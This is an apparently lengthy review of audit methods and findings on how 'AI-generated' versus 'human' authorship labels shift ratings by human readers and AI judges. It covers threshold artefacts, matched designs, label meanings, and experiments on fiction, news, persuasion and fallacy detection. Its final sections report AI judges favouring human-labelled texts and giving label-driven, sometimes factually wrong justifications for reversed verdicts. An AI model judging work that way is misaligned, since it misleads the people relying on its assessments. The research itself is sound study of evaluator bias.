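Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because landlords mainly want to know whether a tenant can pay, and the applications included that information. Landlords therefore had little unseen quality to guess at. Acceptance rates may also help explain the housing results. The spread of unseen quality matters least when evaluators accept about half the applications, and landlords replied positively to between 39% and 59% of majority applicants. Most of the job studies had callback rates between 10% and 33%.

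Neumark sets aside any gap caused by unequal spreads, partly because such a gap depends on the quality of the applications the researchers chose to send. That reasoning is weaker for a selective journal. If most real submissions fall short of the pass mark, a label that widens the spread of reviewers' guesses will raise the acceptance rate outside the audit too. Authors would want to know about this effect, even though it is not a higher or lower standard for AI.

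### When scores avoid the problem

An auditor can often avoid the false gap by asking for a score. In the magazine example, editors' guesses average zero under both labels, so the average score would be the same however widely the guesses vary. Neumark notes that studies of price quotes, which also have a continuous outcome, face a simpler problem than hiring studies. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) had employers rate résumés rather than measuring callbacks, because callbacks reveal preferences only around the threshold.

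Scores don't help if the scale is too short. Suppose raters' impressions of an excellent essay average 9 out of 10 under both labels, with a standard deviation of 1 under the "human" label and 2 under the "AI" label. Raters can't give more than 10, so they record any higher impression as a 10, and this happens more often under the "AI" label. The average score is then 8.9 under the "human" label and 8.6 under the "AI" label. The difference looks like a penalty for AI work, but it comes only from the limit on scores. Coarse grades such as fail, pass and distinction have a similar problem, because each boundary is a pass mark.

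Scores can also differ if evaluators deliberately mark down uncertain work, or if they trust their own impression of a text less when the label says AI. Lower trust reduces the scores of good texts and raises the scores of bad ones, so averaging over a balanced range of quality should largely cancel its effect.

A choice between two texts also avoids the false gap. The two texts carry different labels, so swapping the labels leaves the combined spread of ratings unchanged. Choosing one winner from a large field does not avoid the gap, because the winner needs an unusually high rating, and texts under the label with the wider spread get more of those.

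If the real decision is to accept or reject, the auditor should test texts over a wide range of quality and find, for each label, the quality level at which evaluators accept half of them. A wider spread of guesses makes the acceptance rate rise more slowly with quality, but it doesn't change that level, provided that high and low guesses are equally likely. A stricter pass mark raises it, so with the half-point penalty in the example, an AI article would have to be half a point better than a human one to have an even chance of acceptance.

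This fault affects audits of both people and AI judges. The spread in people's scores comes mostly from differences between evaluators, while the spread in an AI judge's scores can come from differences between repeated calls, which the auditor can measure directly. Suppose an AI judge's scores for a text average 6.8 under both labels, and the pass mark is 7. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 under the "human" label and 0.6 under the "AI" label, the text passes 25% of the time as human work and 37% as AI work. An auditor who recorded each score along with the decision would see that the gap comes from the difference in spread.

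### Whether one evaluator should see both labels

Each evaluator receives both members of a pair in a matched design, and only one in an unmatched design. Matching makes an audit more precise, as the audit of science explanations showed, and requires fewer evaluators. But an evaluator's judgment of one item may affect their judgment of the other, or seeing both may reveal the experiment.

Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, studied how applications to the same employer affect one another. If researchers send each employer two applications with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, each Black applicant competes with two invented White applicants and each White applicant with only one, so the groups differ in the competition they face as well as in their names.

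A strong rival might hurt an applicant by taking the only interview slot, or help by persuading the employer that the whole pool is worth interviewing. Phillips couldn't measure this effect using race, because in a matched design each applicant's race depends on the race of the others. Phillips instead used qualifications that seven earlier experiments had assigned to each applicant independently. Improving one applicant's qualifications raised the other applicants' response rates by 31% as much as it raised that applicant's own.

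Suppose an AI label directly lowers a pitch's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points. If seeing the label also makes the editor suspicious of the other pitch, lowering its acceptance rate by 3 points, the measured gap is only 7 points. If instead the editor has just one slot, and the AI pitch's lower chances raise the other pitch's acceptance rate by 3 points, the measured gap is 13. In the hiring data, spillovers made matched designs understate racial discrimination. Correcting for them raised the estimates by 19% on average, but Phillips had to assume that the spillover from race was proportional to its direct effect, and found signs that this isn't always true.

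Simulations of hiring experiments also suggest that competition between the paired candidates can change callback rates when an employer has few other applicants, because the invented pair then makes up much of the pool. This is less of a problem when auditing a magazine that receives hundreds of pitches a week than a small grant panel with six applications.

Phillips recommends sending one application to each employer, or sending several and assigning the treatment independently to each application. In an AI audit with the second design, some editors would receive two AI-labeled pitches, some two human-labeled ones and some one of each. The auditor could then estimate the label's direct effect and its spillover separately.

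Detection is a greater danger when the signal is unusual. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* describes an experiment with 118 US mortgage loan officers. Each was sent four emails, a week apart and in random order, two from same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples. The response rates were:

| Email | Different-gender couples | Same-gender couples |
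|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 43% |
| Second | 74% | 51% |
| Third | 72% | 60% |
| Fourth | 26% | 43% |

Across all four emails, same-gender couples were about 11 percentage points less likely to get a reply. When the researchers used only the first two emails and excluded any second email from a same-gender couple, the gap was 27 points. They concluded that some loan officers had noticed something odd and changed their behaviour. They had no direct evidence of this, and the sample was small, but the sharp drop in replies to the fourth email is hard to explain any other way.

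Where few authors disclose AI authorship, an explicit statement that AI wrote a paper is unusual, and an editor who received two in the same words within a month might well become suspicious. In a live audit of people, sending each evaluator only one item is therefore safer, even though it makes the estimates less precise.

Participants in a questionnaire know they are in a study and may guess its purpose. They may then behave as they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A rater who sees "Author: human" on one essay and "Author: AI" on the next may give both the same score to appear fair. Another may think the researcher expects a difference and exaggerate one. The auditor can check for this by randomizing the order of the labels and analysing each rater's first score separately, since the rater hasn't yet seen the other label.

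Showing each rater only one label has a weakness too, because it can partly hide a penalty that applies equally to all AI work. A rater who sees eight essays, all labeled AI, may start comparing them with each other and give the best one an 8, just as another rater would give an 8 to the best of eight essays labeled human. Starting every rater with the same two or three unlabeled essays gives them a common standard before the labels appear.

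The case for matching is much stronger with AI judges, because scoring each text in a separate conversation stops one score from affecting another. Competition and spillover return if the auditor puts several texts in one prompt or the judge keeps a memory between requests. Even in a single request, the judge could still detect the audit. For example, a bare "Author: AI" line where real submissions have none might lead a model to treat the task as a bias test. Disclosing authorship in the form the judge would see in ordinary work reduces that risk.

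### Signals that carry more than authorship

A name chosen to signal race may also suggest social class. If employers avoid applicants they think grew up poor, an audit using such names would measure a mixture of responses to race and class. Checks on a signal should therefore test whether people notice the intended meaning and whether they infer any others.

Other signals have the same problem. In some studies that Neumark and Rich reanalysed, membership of a gay organisation signalled an applicant's sexual orientation, but it could also suggest political activism. In the Canadian study, employers said afterwards that they had treated foreign names, education or experience as a sign of possible language problems. Philip Oreopoulos, who ran the study, added information about language skills to some applications to see whether the gap would shrink. In many cases the results didn't fit the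 employers' explanation, so an auditor shouldn't rely on evaluators' own accounts of what a signal meant.

"AI-generated" may suggest that nobody put in much effort, checked the facts or will take responsibility for mistakes. It may also suggest cheating. To find out how much of a label effect comes from assumed effort, the auditor can state the effort under both labels. The following invented scores show how this might work:

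| Information given | "Human" label | "AI" label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author only | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Author, and "published without revision" | 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Author, and "revised by an editor for two days" | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Once raters know how much work went into the text, the gap falls from 0.6 points to 0.2, which suggests that assumptions about effort caused two thirds of the original effect. The added phrase must be believable and mean much the same thing under both labels. "Written in two days" would fail, because readers know an AI model doesn't need two days to write an essay.

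Whether these extra meanings are a fault depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. A journal that wants to know what will happen if it requires authors to disclose AI use needs the full 0.6-point effect, because real disclosures will carry the same associations. A researcher who claims that readers object to AI authorship itself has to separate out the effect of assumptions about effort, and probably about accuracy and honesty too. If the criterion is clarity, a penalty for assumed lack of effort is still a double standard, but it may need a different remedy. For example, if the penalty comes from assumed carelessness, stating that an editor revised the text could remove most of it.

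Extra meanings can affect both people and AI judges. A language model learns from what people have written, including complaints about careless AI text, so it may have picked up the same associations. It may also have others that people don't share. An auditor can easily have an AI judge score the same texts under dozens of descriptions, but should not assume that a phrase that removes the gap in the judge's scores will also remove it in human readers' scores.

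## Testing human raters and what the tests have found

Experiments on human raters have found label effects ranging from none to most of a point on a five-point scale. Differences in what people had to judge explain much of this variation, but not all of it.

### Creative worth

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* provides the largest body of evidence, from 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants typically read one poem or short story and were randomly assigned to see it attributed to an AI or to a person. Most of the experiments described the person only as "a participant in a prior study", so the human label carried little prestige.

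Ratings averaged 6.2% lower when the line named an AI. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, reports a Cohen's d of 0.24 and a statistically significant negative effect in 14 of the 16 experiments. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. At 0.24, a random reader from the "human" group gives a higher rating than a random reader from the "AI" group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

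ChatGPT wrote the texts in the first 15 experiments, so the penalty might have depended on something about its writing. The last experiment used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. Its 1,572 readers rated the stories 0.393 points lower when they thought an AI had written them, and 0.390 points lower when they thought a person had written them with AI help. This suggests that admitting to some AI help lowers a story's ratings about as much as admitting that AI wrote all of it.

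The researchers also tried to shrink the penalty. They switched between first and third person and between poetry and prose, replaced human characters with aliens, gave the AI a name and a gender, and had some participants read about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities beforehand. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Humanizing the AI made it larger in one experiment with 864 people, but not in two later ones with about 900 each. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) had earlier found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but none for short stories. In their later experiments, they found a penalty for stories too, and no consistent difference between first and third person.

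These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because it takes far more people to detect a change in a small effect than to detect the effect itself. The experiment on AI's abilities split 1,526 people into eight groups of about 190. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the whole penalty. The experiment would therefore probably have missed the change even if reading about AI's abilities had eliminated the penalty. A comparison between judging a text's artistry and judging its objective quality had much more statistical power, with 3,590 people in four groups. It would very likely have detected the difference if the penalty existed in only one of the two settings, but it might have missed the difference if the penalty was half as large in one setting as in the other.

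### The authenticity explanation

In eight of the experiments, participants also rated how authentic the writing seemed. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits the label effect into a part that runs through perceived authenticity and a remainder:

total effect (−0.327) ≈ effect through authenticity (−0.292) + remainder (−0.034)

Perceived authenticity could account for about nine tenths of the penalty, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. If so, readers mark the story down because they think nobody meant what it says.

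The calculation assumes that a sense of authenticity makes people like a story more. But the researchers randomly assigned only the label, and someone who likes a story less for another reason may also call it less authentic. In some of the experiments, perceived effort, emotional response and how much the reader liked the author, among other measures, explained the penalty nearly as well, as one would expect if all these questions partly measured the same general impression. Still, authenticity explained the penalty in every experiment that measured it, and it predicted ratings even after the researchers adjusted for the other measures. It is the best candidate explanation so far, but nobody has shown that changing perceived authenticity alone changes the rating.

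*Know Your Author* shows how misleading such a mediation analysis can be. Readers in the study guessed how long the author had spent on a 200-word story. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 with no label and 6 under the AI label. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the stories more. For one of the two stories, the mediation analysis therefore implied that the AI label lowered enjoyment by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale by making the story seem effortless. Yet readers enjoyed that story about equally under the AI label (4.88) and the human label (4.79). Many people probably enjoyed the story first and then inferred that it had taken a long time. To find out whether perceived effort or motive affects enjoyment, researchers need to vary the stated effort or motive at random under both labels.

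### Two papers that seem to limit the penalty

*Know Your Author* used two stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the labels "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" and "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". It found that the label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend. The average rating across the four questions was 0.20 points out of 7 lower with the AI label.

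That result is compatible with the disclosure penalty. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.24 to +0.64 points, and a penalty of the size that Raj and colleagues found would be about 0.34. With 254 readers split between three conditions, the study had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a penalty that size. A drop of more than two thirds of a point is unlikely for cheerful short fiction, but the study provides little evidence about smaller ones. It also excluded 43 people who couldn't remember the label. Exclusions were most common among readers of one story under the human label, so the remaining groups are no longer quite random.

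Readers' responses to the label also depended on their opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend a story labeled as AI work than the same story labeled as human work, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. A sample with more AI enthusiasts would therefore have produced a smaller average penalty, or none.

*Beauty Is Human* points to a different limit on the penalty. Its main data come from an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or by AI, and then named a favourite. After adjusting for the person and the picture, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The link was equally strong for AI-made pictures. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed that a human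 had made it.

So people who dislike AI art can still like it when they don't know what it is. The penalty applies only when a work is labeled as AI or people suspect that it is, and they seem to suspect AI least in the works they like most. This also strengthens the doubt about authenticity, since it suggests that people may reason from "I like this" to "a person made this" as well as the other way round.

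The same paper reanalyses an experiment that did use labels, where the penalty is larger. In it, 466 people rated ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. They rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a 7-point scale when the label named a poet than when it was "an AI program". The poet's reputation must account for some of that difference. Poor writing by the AI can't explain it, because another 230 people, who saw no labels, rated the AI's poems more than a point higher than the poets'.

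### Choosing the better text

Label effects look much larger when raters choose between two texts. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* collected 16,200 choices from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The raters compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the human text.

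| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introduction | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraph | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Swapping the labels shifted the raters' choices by 32 to 37 percentage points. That is a Cohen's h of about 0.65 to 0.78, more than twice the 0.28 for people in *The human-authorship halo*, who also chose between passages. Without labels, the raters had been close to chance at guessing which text a human wrote.

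Several features of the study could have enlarged the effect. The texts were almost evenly matched, so a slight preference for one label could decide many choices. Showing the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" side by side makes authorship the most obvious difference between the texts and gives people paid by the task a quick way to decide. The baseline isn't neutral either, because raters who saw no labels had to guess which text was human before they said which was better, and their guesses were related to their preferences.

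Ratings also seem to exaggerate how much an AI label affects behaviour. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the label didn't reduce what people would pay to finish the story, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. In one of the experiments behind the disclosure penalty, readers were no less willing to give up a 10-cent bonus for another text when they thought an AI had written the first. The stakes were small, so these results don't show how people buy novels.

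### Credibility

Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 estimates of the label effect from 31 studies of news. Readers rated both articles and their sources as slightly less credible under an AI label than under a human label. The researchers tested three possible reasons for the variation between studies, including how much the topic involved people's values. The only statistically significant one was who had actually written the articles, with a larger penalty when the writer was human.

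Readers may doubt a human label on a text that sounds like AI, which would shrink the gap for AI-written articles. The human-written articles may also have been better and had more credibility to lose. But the 31 studies were not randomly assigned to use human or AI articles, and the two groups may also differ in date, topic and label wording. A crossed design avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues ran a small crossed experiment with health answers instead of news, and the AI label lowered trust by about the same amount for both kinds of text. Most experiments in this section use only AI-written texts. If Kim and colleagues' pattern is real, those experiments understate the harm to people whose own writing is falsely labeled as AI.

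*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* also found that readers penalize labeled headlines even when they are true or human-written. It suggests that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved. If so, some of the penalty comes from the label's wording rather than the use of AI, and a label that described what the AI did might reduce it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* found that the loss of perceived accuracy had limited effect on readers' other responses.

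In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* compared social-media posts containing AI-generated images with and without a warning label. The label reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, about the same size as the penalty for creative writing. The penalty for images is much easier to justify. Unlike a photograph, an AI-generated picture of an event is not evidence that the event happened, so viewers who become more doubtful are using relevant information about the source.

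More worryingly, an experiment on science posts found that an AI label meant to make people careful made them worse at telling true from false. In spring 2024, researchers showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The researchers randomised whether a post carried a red line reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility ratings of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points out of 5 and raised those of the false ones.

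The researchers suggest that an AI label makes a false claim seem objective but makes a good explanation seem cold and less expert. A simpler possibility is that the label makes raters trust their own reading less, which pulls scores toward the middle. Posts of middling credibility would help distinguish the two explanations, because their scores should hardly change if raters are only less sure of themselves. The experiment included no such posts, because the researchers kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. It also used only eight posts, which is too few to support a general claim about science communication.

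### Persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured whether people changed their minds. In a 2024 experiment, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message about it. Few people feel strongly about the four policies used, which included geoengineering and pay for college athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model" and others that it came from "a policy expert", both described as trained in US policy. They told the rest nothing about the author.

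The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The effect was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label (95% interval for the difference, −2.89 to +0.80). The AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share the message didn't differ significantly either. Inattention to the labels can't explain the lack of significant differences, because 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it.

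The 90% interval for the AI label against the human label runs from about −2.6 to +0.5 points. This rules out a difference of three points in either direction, the size the researchers designed the study to detect, but not a loss of two points, which would be a fifth of the messages' effect. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. But the exclusions removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Older participants responded significantly less to messages with the AI label, by about three points.

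Other studies, however, have found that messages are less persuasive when attributed to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which participants found arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially if the label called the human an expert. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an AI label also weakened messages that corrected false health claims, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. The same review describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, especially when participants thought they were talking to a human.

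Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. A reader can rate an argument as less persuasive because of its source and still be moved by it. In one study described in the survey, participants rated the source of some advice as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use it. An auditor studying how labeled messages influence people should measure their opinions before and after reading, because ratings of persuasiveness can differ from actual changes in opinion.

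### Spotting errors

Nahar and colleagues found the largest label effect on a rating scale. In January 2026 they recruited 505 Americans to judge the logic of comments on news stories. Each participant got a short introduction to logical fallacies, then rated 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization or an appeal to tradition. Every story had both a sound comment and a fallacious one, shown to different participants, so the choice of stories couldn't favour either kind.

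Each participant saw 32 comments. In four groups, all the comments had the same label, which attributed them to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, depending on the group. A fifth group saw no label. People had actually written the comments with AI assistance. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
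|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Readers rated them about 1.4 points above fallacious comments when there was no label, but only about half a point above under the human label. The pattern was the same among the 415 participants who correctly reported their label.

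Nahar and colleagues think that a human label reassures readers, who then check less. Participants who saw either of the two mainly human labels did finish sooner, in an average of 25 minutes instead of 28, and were just as confident in their answers. But the theory doesn't explain why the unlabeled comments scored so low. Most people presumably expect a comment under a news story to come from a person, yet readers treated unlabeled comments much like AI ones. Perhaps the words "written by human" act as an endorsement that an ordinary comment lacks.

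The difference between the human and AI labels is 0.82 points on a five-point scale, whereas most studies of creative writing and news find small effects, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Real comment sections may also contain fewer fallacies than the test material, and their readers aren't trained to look for them.

The researchers gave the same comments, labels and instructions to three AI judges. Each judged every comment separately, three times.

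| Evaluator | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 | about 1.4 |
| People, human label | about 3.8 | 3.35 | about 0.5 |

The AI judges' scores did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the judges to reason step by step or to act as experts didn't change this, and two smaller open models gave similar results. These results don't show that labels had no effect, because an overall test across the five labels found a small but significant effect, and the study didn't include an equivalence test.

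Being steady is also different from being good at the task. People without labels separated sound from fallacious comments better than any of the three AI judges did, but people who saw the human label did worse than all three models. Hiding the author's identity from human readers would have helped catch bad arguments here more than replacing them with these models. People more often missed hasty generalizations, and the models more often missed appeals to nature and tradition, so a moderator could gain from using both.

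### Why the results differ

The main results side by side are:

| Judgment | Source | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative worth | *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* | 27,491 people | AI against human label | 6.2% lower |
| Short fiction | *Know Your Author* | 254 people | AI against human label | 0.20 of 7 lower, could be chance |
| Better of two texts | *Human Bias in the Face of AI* | 16,200 choices | Swapped against true labels | 32 to 37 percentage points |
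| News credibility | Kim and colleagues | 31 studies | AI against human label | Slightly lower |
| Science posts | Experiment in China | 433 people | AI label against none | True posts lower, false posts higher |
| Policy opinions | *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | 1,601 people | AI against human label | 1.04 of 100 less change, could be chance |
| Logic of fallacious comments | Nahar and colleagues | 505 people | AI against human label | 0.82 of 5 lower |

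AI labels should matter most when raters think the author is part of what they are judging. The clearest support comes from Nakano and colleagues. In 990 evaluations of different kinds of writing, disclosing AI use generally made the writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and the drop was largest for social and personal messages. Readers said the writer seemed less sincere and had made less effort.

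The criterion may also explain why AI assistance lowered ratings so much in the story experiments but not in Nahar and colleagues' study. Their participants understood "human with AI assistance" to mean that an AI had polished a person's ideas. Such polishing is no reason to mark down an argument, but it may be a reason to mark down a story whose value is supposed to lie in its expression. Rewording the question isn't enough to change what people judge, though, since the penalty for stories was about the same whether the instructions asked readers to consider artistry or objective quality.

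The effect of a label also depends on the kind of answer raters give. Labels shifted choices between persuasive paragraphs by 32 percentage points in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, while labels on policy messages had no detectable effect on opinions. People choosing between two labeled paragraphs compare the authors even if they don't mean to, whereas people deciding whether to allow drug imports can think about the policy itself.

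**Ease of checking.** A rater who uses the label to fill gaps in her own knowledge should rely on it less when the work is easy to check. The evidence for this is surprisingly weak. Raters of news summaries had the full article, yet the labels affected their choices more than in the other two tasks. A fallacy is visible in the comment itself, yet many readers missed it when the comment was labeled as human-written. In both cases, the label may have affected whether raters bothered to check. Fallacies are also harder to spot than they seem, since even expert annotators often disagree about them. None of these experiments varied how easy the work was to check. An auditor could do so by giving a random half of the raters a list of claims to check, or by requiring them to explain each comment's reasoning before they score it.

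The gap in Nahar and colleagues' results came from leniency under the human label, so comparing the AI label only with no label would have shown no penalty. Most of the creative-writing experiments had no blind condition, so they can't show how much of the 6.2% is harshness toward AI.

Studies also differ in what readers assume about unlabeled text. In the policy experiment, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. In *Know Your Author*, guesses about writing time suggest that most readers assumed a human author. The same AI label is therefore much more informative to those readers than to people in the policy experiment.

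Public opinion of AI writing may change, and most of these experiments are already old. Raj and colleagues saw no sign of the penalty fading between March 2023 and June 2024, but their last experiment took place two and a half years ago. If readers mark AI stories down because they expect bad writing, the penalty should shrink as they get used to better models, but better writing won't reduce it if they want stories written by a person.

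There are hints both for and against a decline in the gap as people become more familiar with AI. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, but the disclosure-penalty experiments found no consistent link with familiarity. The small gap in *Know Your Author*, whose stories date from 2025, would fit a decline, but its interval is too wide to show one. Nahar and colleagues' very large gap, from 2026, points the other way. The studies differ in nearly everything else, so comparing them by year can't establish whether the gap is shrinking. That would require giving the same texts and labels to newly recruited readers from the same population every year or so.

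## Testing AI judges and what the tests have found

In some experiments, swapping authorship labels has changed about a third of AI judges' choices. In others, a label has moved their scores by less than one point in a hundred. Some of that range comes from how researchers run the tests.

### Running the trials

Each rating should come from a new conversation that contains only the instructions, the text and the label.

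The auditor also has to choose how the judge picks its answer. A language model gives every possible next word or number a probability. With fixed decoding, usually set by a "temperature" of zero, the software always takes the most probable one. With sampled decoding, it draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Fixed decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it can distort a small label effect in either direction, as these invented probabilities show:

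| Judge and label | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Fixed decoding | Average of many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, "human" | 45% | 55% | 7 | 6.55 |
| Judge A, "AI" | 55% | 45% | 6 | 6.45 |
| Judge B, "human" | 10% | 90% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Judge B, "AI" | 40% | 60% | 7 | 6.6 |

Fixed decoding gives Judge A a gap of a full point, although its average falls by only 0.1, and gives Judge B no gap, although its average falls by 0.3. These errors partly cancel out over many texts. With few texts, the auditor should sample several times, or read the probabilities if the provider reveals them. To find out how an existing marking system treats its users, the auditor should use that system's own settings.

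A judge that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first. An audit can balance out that preference by showing each pair in both orders, with true and then flipped labels, which takes four requests per pair.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the order. An auditor can write several versions that a real user might write, run the audit with each, and report the average and spread of the results. An effect that appears with only one version may be due more to that wording than to the judge.

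A company can change a model without changing its name, so the auditor should record the exact version, the date, the settings, the full prompt and the service that relayed the requests. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) calls one of its judges "ChatGPT 4", but its methods section lists it as gpt-4o-mini, a small, low-cost model. A reader who saw only "ChatGPT 4" would attribute the result to the wrong model.

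The auditor should also count missing and unusable replies under each label. If a judge refuses to score texts more often under one label than the other, leaving out the refusals could create a gap in scores or hide one.

### Thirty styles and thirteen judges

*The human-authorship halo*, by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University, found one of the largest effects. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident, a quarrel on a bus followed by some advice about clothes, in 99 styles. The researchers chose 30 of them, including a sonnet, a haiku and a version in Cockney dialect, and gave GPT-4 the plainest version with a one-line instruction to rewrite it in each style.

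The evaluators, 556 people and 13 AI models, chose which of two versions better matched the named style. Each person judged five styles under one label condition. Each model judged all 30 styles under all three conditions three times, with sampled decoding. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Shift from true to flipped |
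|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models shifted toward the version with the human label. The effect size (Cohen's h) ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.28 for people. Each model made only about 90 choices per condition, so the margin of error for a single model is about ±0.3. The least affected models may therefore be no more biased than people.

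According to the paper, the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as people's. But a label changes fewer choices when those choices already vary for other reasons, and people may disagree more than the models do about what sounds like Cockney. Judging by their consistency scores, the models made the same choice in all three runs about two thirds of the time. If people were less consistent than that, the label would have changed more of the models' choices even if people and models gave it equal weight.

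The labels themselves are a bigger problem. The instructions to the AI judges named Queneau as the author of the original story, and the human label then named him again. A judge could reasonably infer that Queneau's own variation was the authoritative one. The researchers repeated the test on AI judges with labels that did not name him:

| Human label and AI label | True labels | Flipped labels | Shift |
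|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same two labels, with fixed decoding | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

The paper describes these shifts as comparable in size to the original, but the effect is about a third smaller with the symmetrical labels. The remaining 23 points are hard to justify, because the judges had both texts in full and the question was only about style. Even an award for the AI did little to reduce them. The repeats did not include people, so nobody knows how much their 13.7-point shift would have shrunk or whether the models would still have shifted more.

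People took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them. They may have used the labels to save effort, as some readers of the fallacious comments seem to have done.

A second experiment tested whether the effect depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote a version in all 30 styles, and each then judged every model's versions, including its own, against Queneau's. Over 17,596 choices, the judges picked the AI's version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with flipped labels. The 25.8-point difference between true and flipped labels has a 95% interval of 24.1 to 27.6.

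Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, shifts ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points. Each combination rests on only 30 styles, so chance must account for some of that range. Cohere's model Command R was the most affected judge, with an average shift of 54.8 points, but the overall shift stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one judge was left out. The result holds for many AI writers but may not hold for other human writers, because the human text in every comparison was Queneau in Wright's translation.

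### The same feature praised and faulted

The judges in the second experiment also explained their choices, which gave the researchers 5,846 pairs of explanations to compare. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with flipped ones. The verdict changed in 32.5% of the pairs. With the net shift of 25.8 points, this implies that about 29 verdicts in every 100 moved toward the human label and about 3 moved away from it. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the labels caused most of these reversals.

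The explanations changed with the verdicts. Queneau's science-fiction version contains invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 cited this word as a sign of real imagination when the text was labeled as human-written, but as an excess that distracted from the story when it was labeled as AI-written.

With haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its criterion when the labels were flipped. Under true labels, it chose Queneau's version for its sparse imagery and didn't mention syllables. Under flipped labels, it chose a version by the model Mistral Nemo for supposedly keeping closer to the five-seven-five syllable pattern. In fact, Queneau's version in translation follows the pattern exactly, while Mistral Nemo's has four lines.

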